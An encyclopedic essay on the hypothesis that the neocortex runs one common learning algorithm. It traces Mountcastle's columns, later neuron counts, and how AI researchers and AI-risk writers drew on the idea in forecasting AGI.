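# Cortical uniformity and the hypothesis of one learning algorithm in the neocortex

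## Mountcastle's proposal and the claims built on it

The neocortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, involved in perception, movement and planning, and in humans also in language. The human neocortex is two to four millimetres thick, contains roughly 16 billion neurons and, with its folds smoothed out, would cover about a fifth of a square metre. Under the microscope, different pieces of it look so much alike that early anatomists named it isocortex, from the Greek for "equal".

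Some neuroscientists and AI researchers have concluded from that sameness that a single learning algorithm, or a small handful, produces the abilities of every part of the cortex. This is called the one-algorithm hypothesis, or the common cortical algorithm. On this view, the cortex learns to see, hear and plan in the same way but from different inputs. The idea goes back to a more modest claim by Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University who recorded from single cells in the cat's cortex in the 1950s and published an influential essay in 1978.

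### Layers, areas and cells

Anatomists count six layers, numbered from the surface down. Layer 1 is mostly fibres, with few cell bodies. Cells in layers 2 and 3 send their output mainly to other parts of the cortex. Layer 4 receives much of the input from the thalamus, a structure below the cortex that relays most sensory signals to it (smell is the usual exception). Layer 5 contains large cells whose fibres leave the cortex for the brainstem, the spinal cord and other deep structures, and many cells in layer 6 send fibres back to the thalamus. This is a simplified picture, since thalamic fibres end in other layers too. A vertical slice through the cortex is a natural thing to study because it contains cells that receive input, cells that send output to several places, and the connections between them.

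About four in five of the neurons are excitatory, meaning their signals make the cells they contact more likely to fire. Most of these are pyramidal cells, which have a cone-shaped body, a long branch reaching up through the layers and an output fibre that can extend a long way. The rest are inhibitory interneurons, which make other cells less likely to fire and mostly connect to nearby cells.

A cortical area is a patch of the sheet with its own connections and role. Primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, gets signals from the eyes through the thalamus, primary auditory cortex (A1) from the ears, and somatosensory cortex from the skin, muscles and joints. The German neurologist Korbinian Brodmann published the best-known map of these areas in 1909, identifying more than forty in the human brain. He drew borders where he saw the thickness of the layers or the packing of the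 cells change. In V1, for example, layer 4 is thick and has sublayers, while in motor cortex it is so faint that anatomists long described it as missing. Anyone who argues for uniformity therefore has to start from a map based on slight differences in how the areas look.

### The recordings of 1957

By the 1950s physiologists could record the firing of one neuron at a time by lowering a fine electrode into a living brain. Mountcastle's group did this in the somatosensory cortex of anesthetized cats. The animal's pulse and breathing moved the brain against the fixed electrode, but a colleague, Davies, damped this movement with a liquid-filled chamber over the opening in the skull. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016), a history of this research, describes how the chamber let the group record from single cells for hours.

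Mountcastle sorted the cells by modality, the kind of stimulus that made them fire steadily: bending of the hairs, pressure on the skin, rotation of a joint, or stimulation of deeper tissue. When the electrode went in at nearly a right angle to the cortical surface, the cells it met usually responded to one modality and to almost the same spot on the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the spot moved gradually as the tip advanced. Mountcastle calculated from the rate of that movement that a vertical group of similar cells could be at most half a millimetre wide. A second vertical track close to the first often met cells of a different modality. He pictured the cortex as a mosaic of such groups, or columns, and suspected that the thalamus laid out the mosaic by sending fibres of different modalities to different places.

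The change of modality matters more here than the agreement about body position. Body position shifts smoothly across the sheet, which gives no reason to divide the sheet in one place instead of another. Modality changes abruptly, which suggests blocks with edges. The crucial observation, according to da Costa and Martin (2010) in *Whose cortical column would that be?*, is that successive cells along a track shared a location on the skin, yet cells responding to light touch and to light pressure lay in separate narrow columns. Because each block runs through the layers, it has its own input and output, which makes it a candidate for a small, complete processing device. Mountcastle called the column an "elementary unit of organization".

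Mountcastle's colleagues were not convinced, and Haueis reports that his co-workers asked him to leave their names off the paper. Neuroanatomists at the time focused on horizontal layers, and the group could not find the electrode tracks afterwards in most of the cat brains. For anatomical support, Mountcastle relied on Rafael Lorente de Nó's drawings of vertical connections in a piece of mouse cortex, which Lorente de Nó had wrongly labelled as auditory. He also cited experiments by Roger Sperry, who made vertical cuts in the visual cortex of cats and found that they could still tell shapes apart, which suggested that sideways connections did not matter much.

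In 1959 Mountcastle and the anatomist Tom Powell repeated the work in macaques, placing thin wires beside the electrode and photographing the surface blood vessels to help them find the electrode tracks. They predicted that the vertical pattern would be clean where the cortex lies flat and mixed where it bends away from the electrode, and that is roughly what they found. They saw no visible border in the tissue where the modality changed.

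The method was also biased, as Mountcastle admitted, because the electrodes tended to miss small cells and anesthesia hid weakly active ones. A larger limitation is that these recordings show what a cell responds to, but very little about what the cell, or the column around it, does with the signal. Cells in a column might share a modality simply because the same thalamic fibres feed them. In the same 1957 paper, Mountcastle tried to explain how a cat can tell two nearby touches apart, and Haueis points out that the explanation did not involve columns.

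Columns spread anyway. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found them in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, where the cells along a vertical track tend to prefer lines of the same tilt, and other groups reported them elsewhere. (Whether the column is a real unit at all became a long dispute, which the cell counts bear on.)

### From column to general principle

"An organizing principle for cerebral function" appeared in 1978 in *The Mindful Brain*, a short book that Mountcastle shared with the biologist Gerald Edelman. In the essay, he generalized from one area of touch cortex to the whole neocortex.

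Mountcastle began with the minicolumn, a vertical strand of roughly a hundred neurons running through the cortical layers and smaller than the column he described in 1957. Da Costa and Martin give his figure for its diameter as 30 to 50 micrometres. In the newer vocabulary, a column is a bundle of minicolumns that share an input. Mountcastle relied on counts by Powell and others, which found nearly the same number of cells in such a strand in many cortical areas and in several species. He added that the main cell types and the vertical pattern of connections recur across the cortex, and that the strands form in much the same way in the embryo, where young neurons migrate outwards one after another along guiding fibres. He concluded that evolution had enlarged the cortex by adding copies of a basic module, without new kinds of neuron or new wiring plans.

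Mountcastle's essay became famous for arguing that if the modules are alike, the processing they do is probably alike too, in kind if not in every detail. Damage to V1 causes blindness and damage to motor cortex causes paralysis, but he attributed such differences between areas to their connections. On his account, motor cortex moves muscles because its output fibres run to the brainstem and spinal cord, and visual cortex serves vision because its input comes from the eyes. Nothing in the local tissue is intrinsically motor or sensory. He concluded that a full account of the local circuit in any one place would apply very widely.

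The second half of Mountcastle's principle gets less attention. He thought that the brain's functions belong to distributed systems, networks that link modules in different areas, and that a single area can contribute to several of them. In a later review of the primate touch cortex, he still presented the unit module and the distributed system together, as one principle. Without the second half, the principle can sound as if any piece of cortex could replace any other. The psychologist Karl Lashley had proposed something close to that, called equipotentiality, in the first half of the century, and The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, an online profile, quotes Mountcastle's flat denial in the essay of any relation to it. Two modules with the same internal design but different connections are not interchangeable in an adult brain, and Mountcastle never suggested that they were.

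He also acknowledged that V1 in primates is an exception, with about two and a half times as many neurons per strand as other areas. He accepted Brodmann's visible differences between areas and attributed them largely to outside connections, so that an area with heavy thalamic input, for instance, would have a thicker layer 4. That is a reasonable guess, but it could explain almost any difference an anatomist might find.

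Mountcastle restated the view in 1997 in a review for the journal *Brain*, "The columnar organization of the neocortex". He gave slightly more definite numbers, with 80 to 100 neurons in a primate minicolumn, more than twice as many in a V1 minicolumn, and 50 to 80 minicolumns in a column 300 to 500 micrometres across. His general statement is more guarded than its reputation suggests. He wrote that modules can vary in cell type, cell number, connections and even mode of processing from one large entity of the brain to another, but are basically similar in design and operation within any one entity.

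The scope of Mountcastle's claim depends on what counts as a large entity. If the whole neocortex is one, and the hippocampus or the thalamus another, the bold claim of 1978 is unchanged. If each cortical area is one, he was claiming uniformity within V1 and within A1 but leaving open whether the two work in the same way. The review describes circuits that repeat "within each area", which fits the weaker reading better. People who cite Mountcastle for a single cortical operation nearly always rely on the 1978 essay.

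### Five claims that run together

Several separate claims lie between "the cortex looks the same everywhere" and "somebody could write down its learning algorithm", and it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing. The word "algorithm" already goes beyond what Mountcastle proposed. In 2004 the computer engineer Jeff Hawkins credited him with a "common algorithm", but The Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle had proposed a similar processing function.

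An example with two computer chips helps distinguish the claims. Suppose the chips have identical circuits, but one times the motor in a washing machine and the other filters out background noise in a hearing aid.

Structural uniformity is the claim that cortical areas share the same layers, cell types, cell numbers and local wiring. The chips are completely uniform in the equivalent sense. In the cortex, evidence for the claim would be matching cell counts across areas, the same cell types in similar proportions, and local connections that follow one pattern. Consistent differences in any of these, or a cell type found only in some areas, would count against it. The claim is awkward to test because uniformity is a matter of degree. Mountcastle's own account included V1 as an exception on cell numbers, and he set no limit on how many such exceptions were acceptable.

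Operational uniformity is the claim that all cortical areas perform the same basic computation on whatever input they receive. Structural uniformity does not entail it. Computer chips with identical circuits can do different jobs because they run different programs, and each chip holds its program as a pattern of electric charge that a wiring diagram leaves out. An engineer who examined only the circuits might wrongly conclude that the chips do the same job. In the cortex, an obvious place for a similar hidden difference is the strengths of the synapses, the contacts between neurons. Cell counts and stained layers do not reveal these strengths.

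The chips do share an operation, as a defender of Mountcastle could point out, since each fetches an instruction, carries it out and fetches the next. But that doesn't explain washing or hearing. A description of the cortex can be too general in the same way. "Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold" roughly describes every cortical area, but it describes the spinal cord about as well. Evidence for operational uniformity has to be more specific. For example, a rule for how V1 transforms its input might also predict A1's responses when sounds replace images. Evidence against uniformity would be two areas that receive comparable signals and transform them differently.

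The one-algorithm hypothesis is about how cortical areas acquire their functions. If two chips run the same learning program, but one is trained on recordings of speech and the other on photographs, they will end up storing different numbers and carrying out different operations. Two chips with the same finished noise filter built in would perform the same operation without learning anything. So whether two trained areas perform the same operation does not settle whether they use the same learning algorithm.

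Finding the same rule of synaptic change in distant areas would support the hypothesis, as would finding that an area picks up another area's skills when it receives that area's signals early enough in life. An area that gets those signals and never learns to use them would count against it. So would learning rules that differ from place to place, or an elaborate ability present before any relevant experience. The words "or a small handful" make the test somewhat vague. Two learning rules would fit the hypothesis and forty would not, but its supporters have not said where the limit lies.

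A further claim, compactness, is that the learner's full specification is short. Repetition is weak evidence for this, because a factory can put the same program on a million chips whether it is ten lines long or ten million. Repetition does mean that a description of one module, together with a plan of how the copies connect, would cover the whole sheet, but the module may still be intricate and the plan may be long. The best evidence for compactness would be a short program that acquires the abilities of several cortical areas from raw sensory data. It would be evidence against compactness if every working model needed a large body of separate detail for each area. The specification is also much shorter if it includes only the rule for changing synapses than if it also includes the initial wiring, the timing of development and the signals from the thalamus that the rule depends on.

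Discoverability, the claim that researchers could find the learner by insight or by studying the brain, is partly a claim about the researchers. Compactness presumably helps with discovery but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a chip may run a very short program that scrambles its input with a secret key. If the manufacturer has locked the chip so that outsiders can't read its memory, a person could watch the inputs and outputs for years without working out the program. Anyone with enough patience could copy a long program from an unlocked chip.

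Mountcastle's remark that one local circuit would shed light on all the others bears on whether the algorithm is discoverable. If he was right, researchers can study the cortex wherever it is easiest to reach, such as the touch cortex of a mouse, and apply what they learn to areas that are harder to study. That would save a great deal of work, though the circuit they chose would be no easier to understand. The only conclusive evidence for discoverability would be finding the algorithm and showing that it works. Short of that, it would be encouraging if a theory built on data from one area kept predicting results in others. Evidence against discoverability is harder to get, because decades without success could mean that the problem is beyond people, or only that their instruments were too coarse.

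## How AI researchers and writers on AI risk used the idea

Mountcastle's proposal was familiar to neuroscientists long before it caught on in AI. Jeff Hawkins's popular book *On Intelligence* (2004) did much to introduce it to the field. *Even when contrarians win, they lose*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many writers on AI risk publish, reports an interview in which the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng credits Hawkins with publicizing the hypothesis. Ng said the idea had pushed him, as a young researcher, towards work that might lead to general AI.

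### Ng's hope and Altman's version of it

Ng sets out the argument in a lecture for his online machine learning course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that could do anything a typical person can. He thinks simulating the brain would be an incredibly difficult route to AGI, because the units in an artificial neural network are far simpler than real neurons and nobody understands how the brain works. His hope comes from animal experiments in which researchers redirected visual signals to the auditory or somatosensory cortex, and the tissue learned to see. He says a lot of intelligence may come from one learning algorithm or a small handful, which people could program into a computer if they worked out what they were.

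He adds some looser examples: a camera that sends its image to a blind person's tongue as a grid of voltages, people who navigate by the echoes of their own clicks, a belt that always buzzes on its north side, and a frog that learned to use a surgically added third eye. Not all of these bear on the hypothesis. The belt's signal arrives through the skin, so the wearer may be using touch cortex for touch, without any area taking over another's work. The frog has no neocortex, so if its brain can use an extra eye, this kind of flexibility doesn't depend on a uniform cortex.

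Ng presents the one-algorithm hypothesis as a possibility and hopes the algorithm can be discovered. He tells his students that he doesn't know whether the brain uses so few algorithms and that, if it does, nobody knows what they are. He says AGI might take decades or centuries. He talks about discovering an approximation to the algorithm, which is a less demanding goal than finding the brain's own, and he doesn't claim that the algorithm is short.

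Sam Altman, who went on to co-found OpenAI, gave a firmer version in a 2014 blog post, *AI*. He reported Ng's belief that learning comes from a single algorithm and added that programs might learn general-purpose things "if we can just figure out this one general-purpose algorithm". Most of his caveats were about how hard that would be. He wrote that billions of neurons working on the same principle produce behaviour that is very hard to predict or model, and he quoted a friend who compared the problem to reverse engineering the latest Intel processor when all you know is how a transistor works. He also wondered whether computers would ever be creative, but Jones (2023) recounts in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* that he had dropped this doubt by 2023.

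Altman returned to the hypothesis in 2015 in *Machine Intelligence*, a two-part post arguing that superhuman AI might wipe out humanity and that governments should regulate its development. He wrote that many respected researchers believe there is effectively one algorithm "for all intelligence", a broader claim than one algorithm for the cortex. He also recalled that his undergraduate adviser was excited about AI again because brain research made it seem possible that there was only one algorithm to find. Altman used the hypothesis to argue that nobody understands human intelligence well enough to know how far off AGI is: "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away." He therefore thought it sloppy to assume that superhuman AI must be distant. His argument holds as long as there is a fair chance that the algorithm exists and that somebody could find it soon.

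Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, planned to make a similarly modest claim in a blog post about transformative AI. *A lightly-edited email conversation* (Marblestone and Karnofsky, 2016) discusses his claim that the brain possibly, though not necessarily, uses a small number of basic algorithms or learning rules for most important cognitive tasks.

### Where the evidence ran out in 2012

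Dean, Corrado and Shlens, three researchers at Google, had already tried to assess how far the evidence went in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (2012). They state the single-algorithm hypothesis as a claim about all or most cortical computation. They compare it with a modular hypothesis, which holds that the mind consists mainly of stable circuits that each have a particular competence and are fairly isolated from one another. Their third hypothesis is that scaling up an ape's cortex could account for much of the difference between ape and human minds.

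Dean and colleagues give a qualified yes to all three, though people who argue about AI often treat the first two as rivals. The first two are compatible if, as Mountcastle thought, connections are enough to give a piece of cortex its own job. Dean and colleagues use the example of Brodmann area 4, the primary motor cortex, which every voluntary movement has to pass through.

For evidence of a single algorithm, Dean and colleagues rely on the rewiring experiments and on computer models by Andrew Saxe and colleagues, including Ng. Saxe's group tested whether several existing learning algorithms would reproduce the response properties of cells in the primary sensory areas. The algorithms gave similar results, and none was obviously the best. The group suggested that a "qualitatively similar" learning algorithm operates throughout the primary sensory cortex. Dean and colleagues point out that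 this is already a weaker claim than Mountcastle's.

They try to extend it to movement with a proposal by neuroscientist Emanuel Todorov. On his account, the sensory areas use a form of Bayesian inference to combine incoming signals with expectations from higher areas. The motor cortex could do the same with groups of muscles that work together, treating them roughly as the visual cortex treats the features of an image.

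The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was harder to fit to the single-algorithm hypothesis. Brain-imaging studies by Etienne Koechlin suggested that part of it, together with Broca's area, a region involved in producing speech, arranges actions and thoughts into nested sequences that serve internal goals. Dean and colleagues thought this would take more sophisticated inference than either candidate algorithm could provide, though they allowed that the sensory and motor areas might have the same ability. They found some evidence for a single algorithm in the primary sensory and motor areas but called it premature to generalize further.

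They therefore endorse operational uniformity for a few areas, though much of their evidence concerns learning. On compactness, they say only that natural selection would probably stumble on a parsimonious algorithm eventually, and they don't discuss whether people could find it. The areas where they found support don't include those for planning, language and abstract thought, which matter a great deal for AGI.

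### Cannell's universal learner

Jacob Cannell (2015) gave the boldest version in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on LessWrong. He argues against the view of the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the mind is a collection of many specialized programs, which evolution built for separate problems such as recognizing faces or choosing mates. Cannell holds that people learn every significant mental algorithm. He exempts the machinery of learning and reward, the brain's rough initial layout, and a small library of simple innate circuits.

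Cannell argues that the cortex uses one learning algorithm and also that the brain's genetic instructions are compact. The genome can hold only a limited amount of information, every extra piece is a disadvantage, and evolution finds short designs far more easily than long ones. Genes can specify each connection in a tiny brain, but a large brain has to grow by repeating simple patterns. Human V1 has about 200 million neurons, and Cannell sees no reason why it should need more initial instructions than any other module. However, he calls the learning and reward machinery "somewhat complicated" and warns against expecting a practical learner to fit into a few lines of mathematics. Much of that machinery is also outside the cortex, so finding the cortical algorithm would not supply all of it. In his account, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, act as a central controller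 that learns to route signals between cortical modules.

Cannell also thought researchers already had most of what they needed. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers by repeatedly adjusting their connections to reduce error, was succeeding at vision, speech recognition and Atari games with simple general methods. He expected AGI around the time people could train networks with computing power similar to the brain's, and thought a large organization might soon be able to do so. If the learner is general, its training data largely determine what kind of mind it becomes, so he proposed raising and testing AI systems in simulated worlds without computer technology, where they wouldn't know they were in a simulation.

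Some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He writes that a wide variety of learning algorithms can reproduce cortical features when trained on suitable sensory data, and he calls this "a computational proof of the one-learning-algorithm hypothesis". The finding does show that a single general algorithm could be enough to produce those features. But if many algorithms produce the same features, researchers can't use the features to identify which algorithm the cortex uses, and two areas could run different algorithms and still look alike to a physiologist.

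A critical reader objected in the comments that specialized regions appear in much the same places in different people, and even across species. The reader added that damage to one region can cause a specific and often lasting disability, and that many mammals are capable of complex behaviour at birth. The reader suggested that if the brain has a general learner, it may be an inefficient backup for when the specialized modules fail. Cannell answered that damage destroys whatever a region has learned, so both sides should expect the disabilities, which seems right. He also called the rewiring results, along with tongue vision and echolocation, "decisive" against evolved modules, at least in the cortex. That goes too far, since he concedes in his essay that rewired auditory cortex gives poorer vision than normal visual cortex. He guesses that crude surgery is to blame, but a partly innate difference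 between the two areas would have the same effect.

Writers on AI risk also disagreed about what would follow if the hypothesis were true. *Even when contrarians win, they lose* says that it would make a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, vastly more likely. The post doesn't explain why, but presumably one team could suddenly find a single missing piece. Cannell uses the hypothesis to support the economist Robin Hanson, who expected future AI systems to get their abilities mainly from vast amounts of learned content and computing power, and little from new designs. The difference depends on whether the algorithm is still missing. If deep learning already supplies something close enough, progress depends on hardware and data, although Cannell thought that even then AGI might appear suddenly.

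### AlphaGo and the timing of AGI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, at first argued that no simple principle could explain intelligence. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". In his account, each part of the mind does a job for the others, as the heart supplies the body with oxygen, and removing one part can stop the whole system from working. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain everything, as a unifying equation does in physics. He wrote that they tried one supposed essence of intelligence after another and discarded each when it failed, along with any useful parts. Neural networks could be trained on many kinds of problem, but he thought this fell well short of general intelligence.

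This denies compactness and, by implication, the one-algorithm hypothesis. Yudkowsky opens by noting that the cortex has 52 areas per hemisphere that differ in their cellular structure. That is no better as evidence than the opposite argument from uniformity, because areas that look different may compute the same thing. His stronger argument, taken partly from Cosmides and Tooby, is that natural selection keeps whatever helps at the time and has no special tendency to produce simple, general designs.

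By January 2016 Yudkowsky was much more open to a simple answer. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had just beaten the European Go champion by five games to none, using neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that human masters learn Go by intuition because the human cortical algorithm generalizes well. Deep learning now seemed able to do something similar, and a single network design had already learned many old computer games. Zhu (2020), in *How uniform is the neocortex?*, quotes his conclusion that AI might be getting close to "neural algorithms that generalize well, the way that the human cortical algorithm generalizes well". Yudkowsky took this as a sign that AGI might be near, though he did not say that deep learning itself would produce it. His new claim, still hedged, was that human intelligence may not be very complicated,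 and he assumed without argument that a human cortical algorithm exists.

In *AlphaGo: Mastering the ancient game of Go with Machine Learning*, a LessWrong thread about the result, a reader replied that the argument "proves too much". People could have made the same argument when programs began to beat professionals at draughts or chess, since chess players don't use a different cortical algorithm from Go players. This objection works against an argument from the Go result alone, but less well against an argument from one network design learning many different games, which the chess programs had never come close to doing.

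In a post for a project on forecasting when AGI will arrive, Alex Zhu treats the uniformity of the cortex as one of the variables behind the forecasts and uses results from machine learning as evidence for it. Before learning about deep learning, Zhu had thought it most likely that recognizing images, speaking and playing Go depended on quite different and perhaps arbitrarily complex processes. The evidence for flexible cortex didn't rule that out. Stem cells also start out alike and become different tissues depending on their surroundings, and a cortical area might carry one built-in program that visual signals switch on and another that sound switches on. Then a single general method, training neural networks on large amounts of data, matched or beat people at all three kinds of task. Go was the biggest surprise, because judging a position seems to take strategic understanding. Without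 looking any moves ahead, AlphaGo Zero played nearly as well as the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion. Zhu concluded that general learning algorithms exist, which makes it more likely that the cortex uses one.

That is a reasonable step, but someone who accepts both Zhu's argument and Yudkowsky's can easily count AlphaGo twice. Yudkowsky had assumed that the cortex has a general algorithm and used AlphaGo to argue that machines were approaching it. Zhu used the success of machines, including AlphaGo, to argue that the cortex has such an algorithm. AlphaGo would then count once as evidence about the brain and again as evidence that AI has caught up with what the brain does.

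Zhu asserts the one-algorithm hypothesis as the simplest explanation and leans towards compactness. Zhu says the post's conclusion depends on how closely the "intuition" of artificial networks resembles human intuition, and believes the resemblance is deep. Zhu favours predictive coding as a candidate for the common operation, but admits to confusion about how much physiological evidence there is for it. In this theory, each level of the cortex predicts the signals from the level below and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. A commenter under the post largely agreed about uniformity but thought that the cortex's algorithms differ from those of today's most popular neural networks. On that view, deep learning would reveal little about how the cortex works even if the cortex were perfectly uniform.

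Another reader said the post was their first major reason to believe that "an AI with a simple single architectural pattern scaled up sufficiently could become AGI", and that events since then had seemed to support this. This belief about AI could be true even if the cortex used many different algorithms.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, thinks the cortex is a patchwork. In a passage Zhu quotes, he calls deep learning a "wild oversimplification" of a cortex with hundreds of areas that differ in anatomy and "likely" in function. He thus rejects structural uniformity outright and operational uniformity a little more cautiously. Zhu suggests that disagreement about how closely machine intuition resembles human intuition explains much of the disagreement about AI timelines. He contrasts Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who had predicted since 2009 that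 human-level AGI would arrive in the 2020s, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought it was more than a century away. Legg and Brooks fit the pattern, but Marcus fits it less well, because he gave 20 to 50 years, while Ng, who hopes the hypothesis is true, allows for centuries.

### Sutskever's use of hemisphere removal

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the company Safe Superintelligence, brought up people who have lost half their brain. He was asking how evolution gave people social desires, such as wanting to be in good standing with others, rather than arguing for a single algorithm. A taste for food that smells good is easy to explain, because the genome can connect a smell sensor to the cells that signal reward. No sensor detects social standing, so the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information.

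Sutskever considered whether evolution might have tied a desire to activity at a particular location in the cortex. The cortex is uniform, he said, but its neurons exchange signals mostly with their neighbours, so the cells that handle speech, for instance, have to sit together in a region. These regions end up in mostly the same places in everyone. He rejected the idea because some people have half their brain removed in childhood and, as he put it, still have all their brain regions, squeezed into the remaining hemisphere. He concluded that the locations can't be fixed, and how evolution did it remains a mystery to him.

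He states as background that the cortex is uniform and gives no evidence for it. He also feels strongly that the social desires are "baked in", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn everything important. Zhu, by contrast, had cited as direct evidence for general-purpose cortex the case of a man who lost his left hemisphere at five and later graduated from college.

Sutskever comes closer to compactness and discoverability at the end of the interview, when Patel asks how he chooses research ideas. He looks for beauty, simplicity and "correct inspiration from the brain", and thinks it plausible that the brain changes its connections by some local learning rule. In 2002, Yudkowsky might well have called this physics envy. But Sutskever also says that nobody yet knows how to build a system that learns as well as a person, and guesses that it will take 5 to 20 years.

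### A survey with six replies

Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos sought neuroscientists' views for *Survey on cortical uniformity*. They wrote to 135 experts who had been invited speakers at two conferences, and six replied. Each of the three questions offered a choice between two strong statements.

The first question was whether the cortex consists of a few relatively simple structures repeated throughout, or whether each area has its own computationally distinct building blocks. The few who answered leaned towards distinct building blocks. The second was whether the genome directly encodes how each area processes information or sets only the areas' location, extent and general connections. Here they favoured the smaller role for the genome, which fits the one-algorithm hypothesis. On the third, all six thought that even a rough understanding of the neocortex would require studying each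 area in depth, contrary to Mountcastle's hope that understanding one local circuit would help explain the rest.

Six replies are too few to establish what neuroscientists believe, and the other 129 recipients may have ignored the email for reasons connected with their views, such as finding the choices crude. One of the six refused to answer the first two questions, and a respondent complained that these questions left no room for developmental plasticity, the way experience shapes the growing brain. A commenter calculated from the replies a 99 per cent chance that most of a hundred experts would agree with the six on the third question, but wrongly treated the six as a random sample.

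Sevilla and Villalobos didn't consider the sample representative either. They asked LessWrong readers to predict how a majority of experts would have answered if more had replied, so the resulting numbers are the readers' guesses about what neuroscientists think.

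## Cell counts and the search for a repeating column

The cell counts that Mountcastle relied on came from Powell's laboratory in Oxford, which published them in full two years after his essay. They followed from an unexpected finding by Powell's colleague Sloper, who had compared the motor cortex of monkeys with part of their touch cortex. The two areas differ in thickness and look different under the microscope, yet a narrow strip through the full depth of either one contained the same number of neurons. Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, checked whether that number held for the rest of the cortex and for other mammals.

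### A hundred and ten neurons

They embedded brain tissue in wax, cut it into sections 25 micrometres thick, as close to perpendicular to the cortical surface as they could, and stained the sections. Two observers, working independently, then counted every neuron with a distinct nucleus in strips 30 micrometres wide, running from the surface to the white matter, the mass of fibres under the cortex. They made forty counts in each area of each macaque and twenty per area in the other species.

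The main sample came from two mice, two rats, two cats, three macaques and two young men who had died in accidents. In each species, Rockel and colleagues counted neurons in frontal, motor, somatosensory, parietal and temporal cortex and in V1. Apart from V1 in the primates, every average was between 102 and 115 neurons, with the lowest in human motor cortex and the highest in macaque parietal cortex. Human motor cortex is almost three times as thick as a mouse's, so about the same number of neurons is spread over a greater depth.

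Primate V1 was the exception that Mountcastle had acknowledged, with 268 neurons per strip in macaques, 259 in humans, and between 268 and 279 in a chimpanzee, a baboon and three smaller primates. The cortex just outside V1 had the usual 110, as did V1 in mice, rats and cats. In a tree shrew, the part of V1 that serves one eye had 110 and the part that serves both eyes had 193. Rockel and colleagues suspected that the extra neurons were related to combining signals from two eyes, but they couldn't test this in the primates because they couldn't find the region that serves one eye. They also thought there might be exceptions in other specialized areas, such as Broca's area or the auditory cortex of bats.

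Two mistakes give some idea of how reliable the method was. The group counted only about 170 neurons in one macaque's V1, then found that the sections were 15 micrometres thick instead of 25, which should reduce a count of 270 to about 160. The count in human V1 was also too low at first, because the observers had missed many small cells that deeper staining revealed. The count in the neighbouring cortex stayed at 110 after the deeper staining. This supports the figure for V1, but it also shows that observers can miss many neurons when the stain is weak.

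Later researchers usually report neurons per square millimetre of cortical surface. The strip covers 0.030 × 0.025 = 0.00075 square millimetres, so 110 neurons per strip is about 147,000 per square millimetre, and the 270 in primate V1 is 360,000. But fixing and embedding shrink the tissue. In one human brain, Rockel and colleagues measured a shrinkage of 18 per cent in length, which reduces a square millimetre of fresh cortex to 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.67 square millimetres. Correcting for this gives roughly 99,000 neurons under each square millimetre of fresh cortex, and 242,000 in primate V1. Two laboratories could therefore report densities for the same brain that differ by a factor of about 1.5 just because only one corrected for shrinkage.

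Researchers argued about the result for thirty years before anyone repeated the experiment with modern stereology, a set of sampling rules designed to count each cell once whatever its size. In older counts, a large cell was more likely to be cut in two and counted in both sections. Carlo and Stevens (2013) used stereology in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited* and confirmed the original report. They also found that the number of glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, under a square millimetre of cortical surface depends on how thick the cortex is, whatever the area or species.

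### Gradients and zones

Other groups were getting different answers with the isotropic fractionator. In this method, the researcher grinds a piece of cortex into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stains them, and counts the nuclei in a small measured volume. An antibody that binds to the nuclei of neurons then shows what share of the nuclei are neuronal. Unlike counting cells in a slice, this doesn't require anyone to judge whether a strip is vertical, and a laboratory can process the whole cortical sheet piece by piece.

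In 2010, Christine Collins, Jon Kaas and colleagues counted neurons across the cortex of galagos (small nocturnal primates), owl monkeys, macaques and baboons. V1 had the most neurons for its weight, other visual areas had relatively many, and motor cortex had few. Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay (2012), in *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex*, reanalysed the data and found a gradient from the front and side of the cortex to the back and middle. Along it, the number of neurons under a square millimetre varies about fivefold, while the thickness of the cortex varies only about twofold. The back of the cortex has more neurons, but they are packed so tightly that it is thinner on average, which may be why nobody had noticed the gradient. Cahalane and colleagues then examined sections from four more monkey species under the microscope and found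 the same trend in density, although it was not statistically significant in one species.

Their explanation is the timing of development. In primates, the embryo starts making neurons at about the same time throughout the cortex but stops earlier at the front, by as much as three weeks in some parts of the macaque's frontal cortex. The back therefore has more time to produce neurons. Density also varies locally. In the baboon, primary sensory areas were 1.26 times as dense as other cortex would be in the same position.

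In *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013) divided the mouse cortex into 18 areas and found a 4.5-fold range in neurons per square millimetre. Rockel and colleagues had also counted neurons in mice, so the two sets of results can be compared, though the names of the areas correspond only roughly.

| Mouse cortex | Rockel and colleagues: neurons per strip | Relative to motor cortex | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues: neurons per mm² | Relative to motor cortex |
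|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 109 | 1.00 | 66,598 | 1.00 |
| Somatosensory | 112 | 1.02 | 83,689 (face); 111,319 (limbs and trunk) | 1.26; 1.67 |
| Frontal | 111 | 1.01 | 42,013 | 0.63 |
| Parietal | 105 | 0.96 | 59,653 | 0.90 |
| Temporal, including auditory | 111 | 1.01 | 79,178 | 1.19 |
| V1 | 112 | 1.03 | 90,650 | 1.36 |

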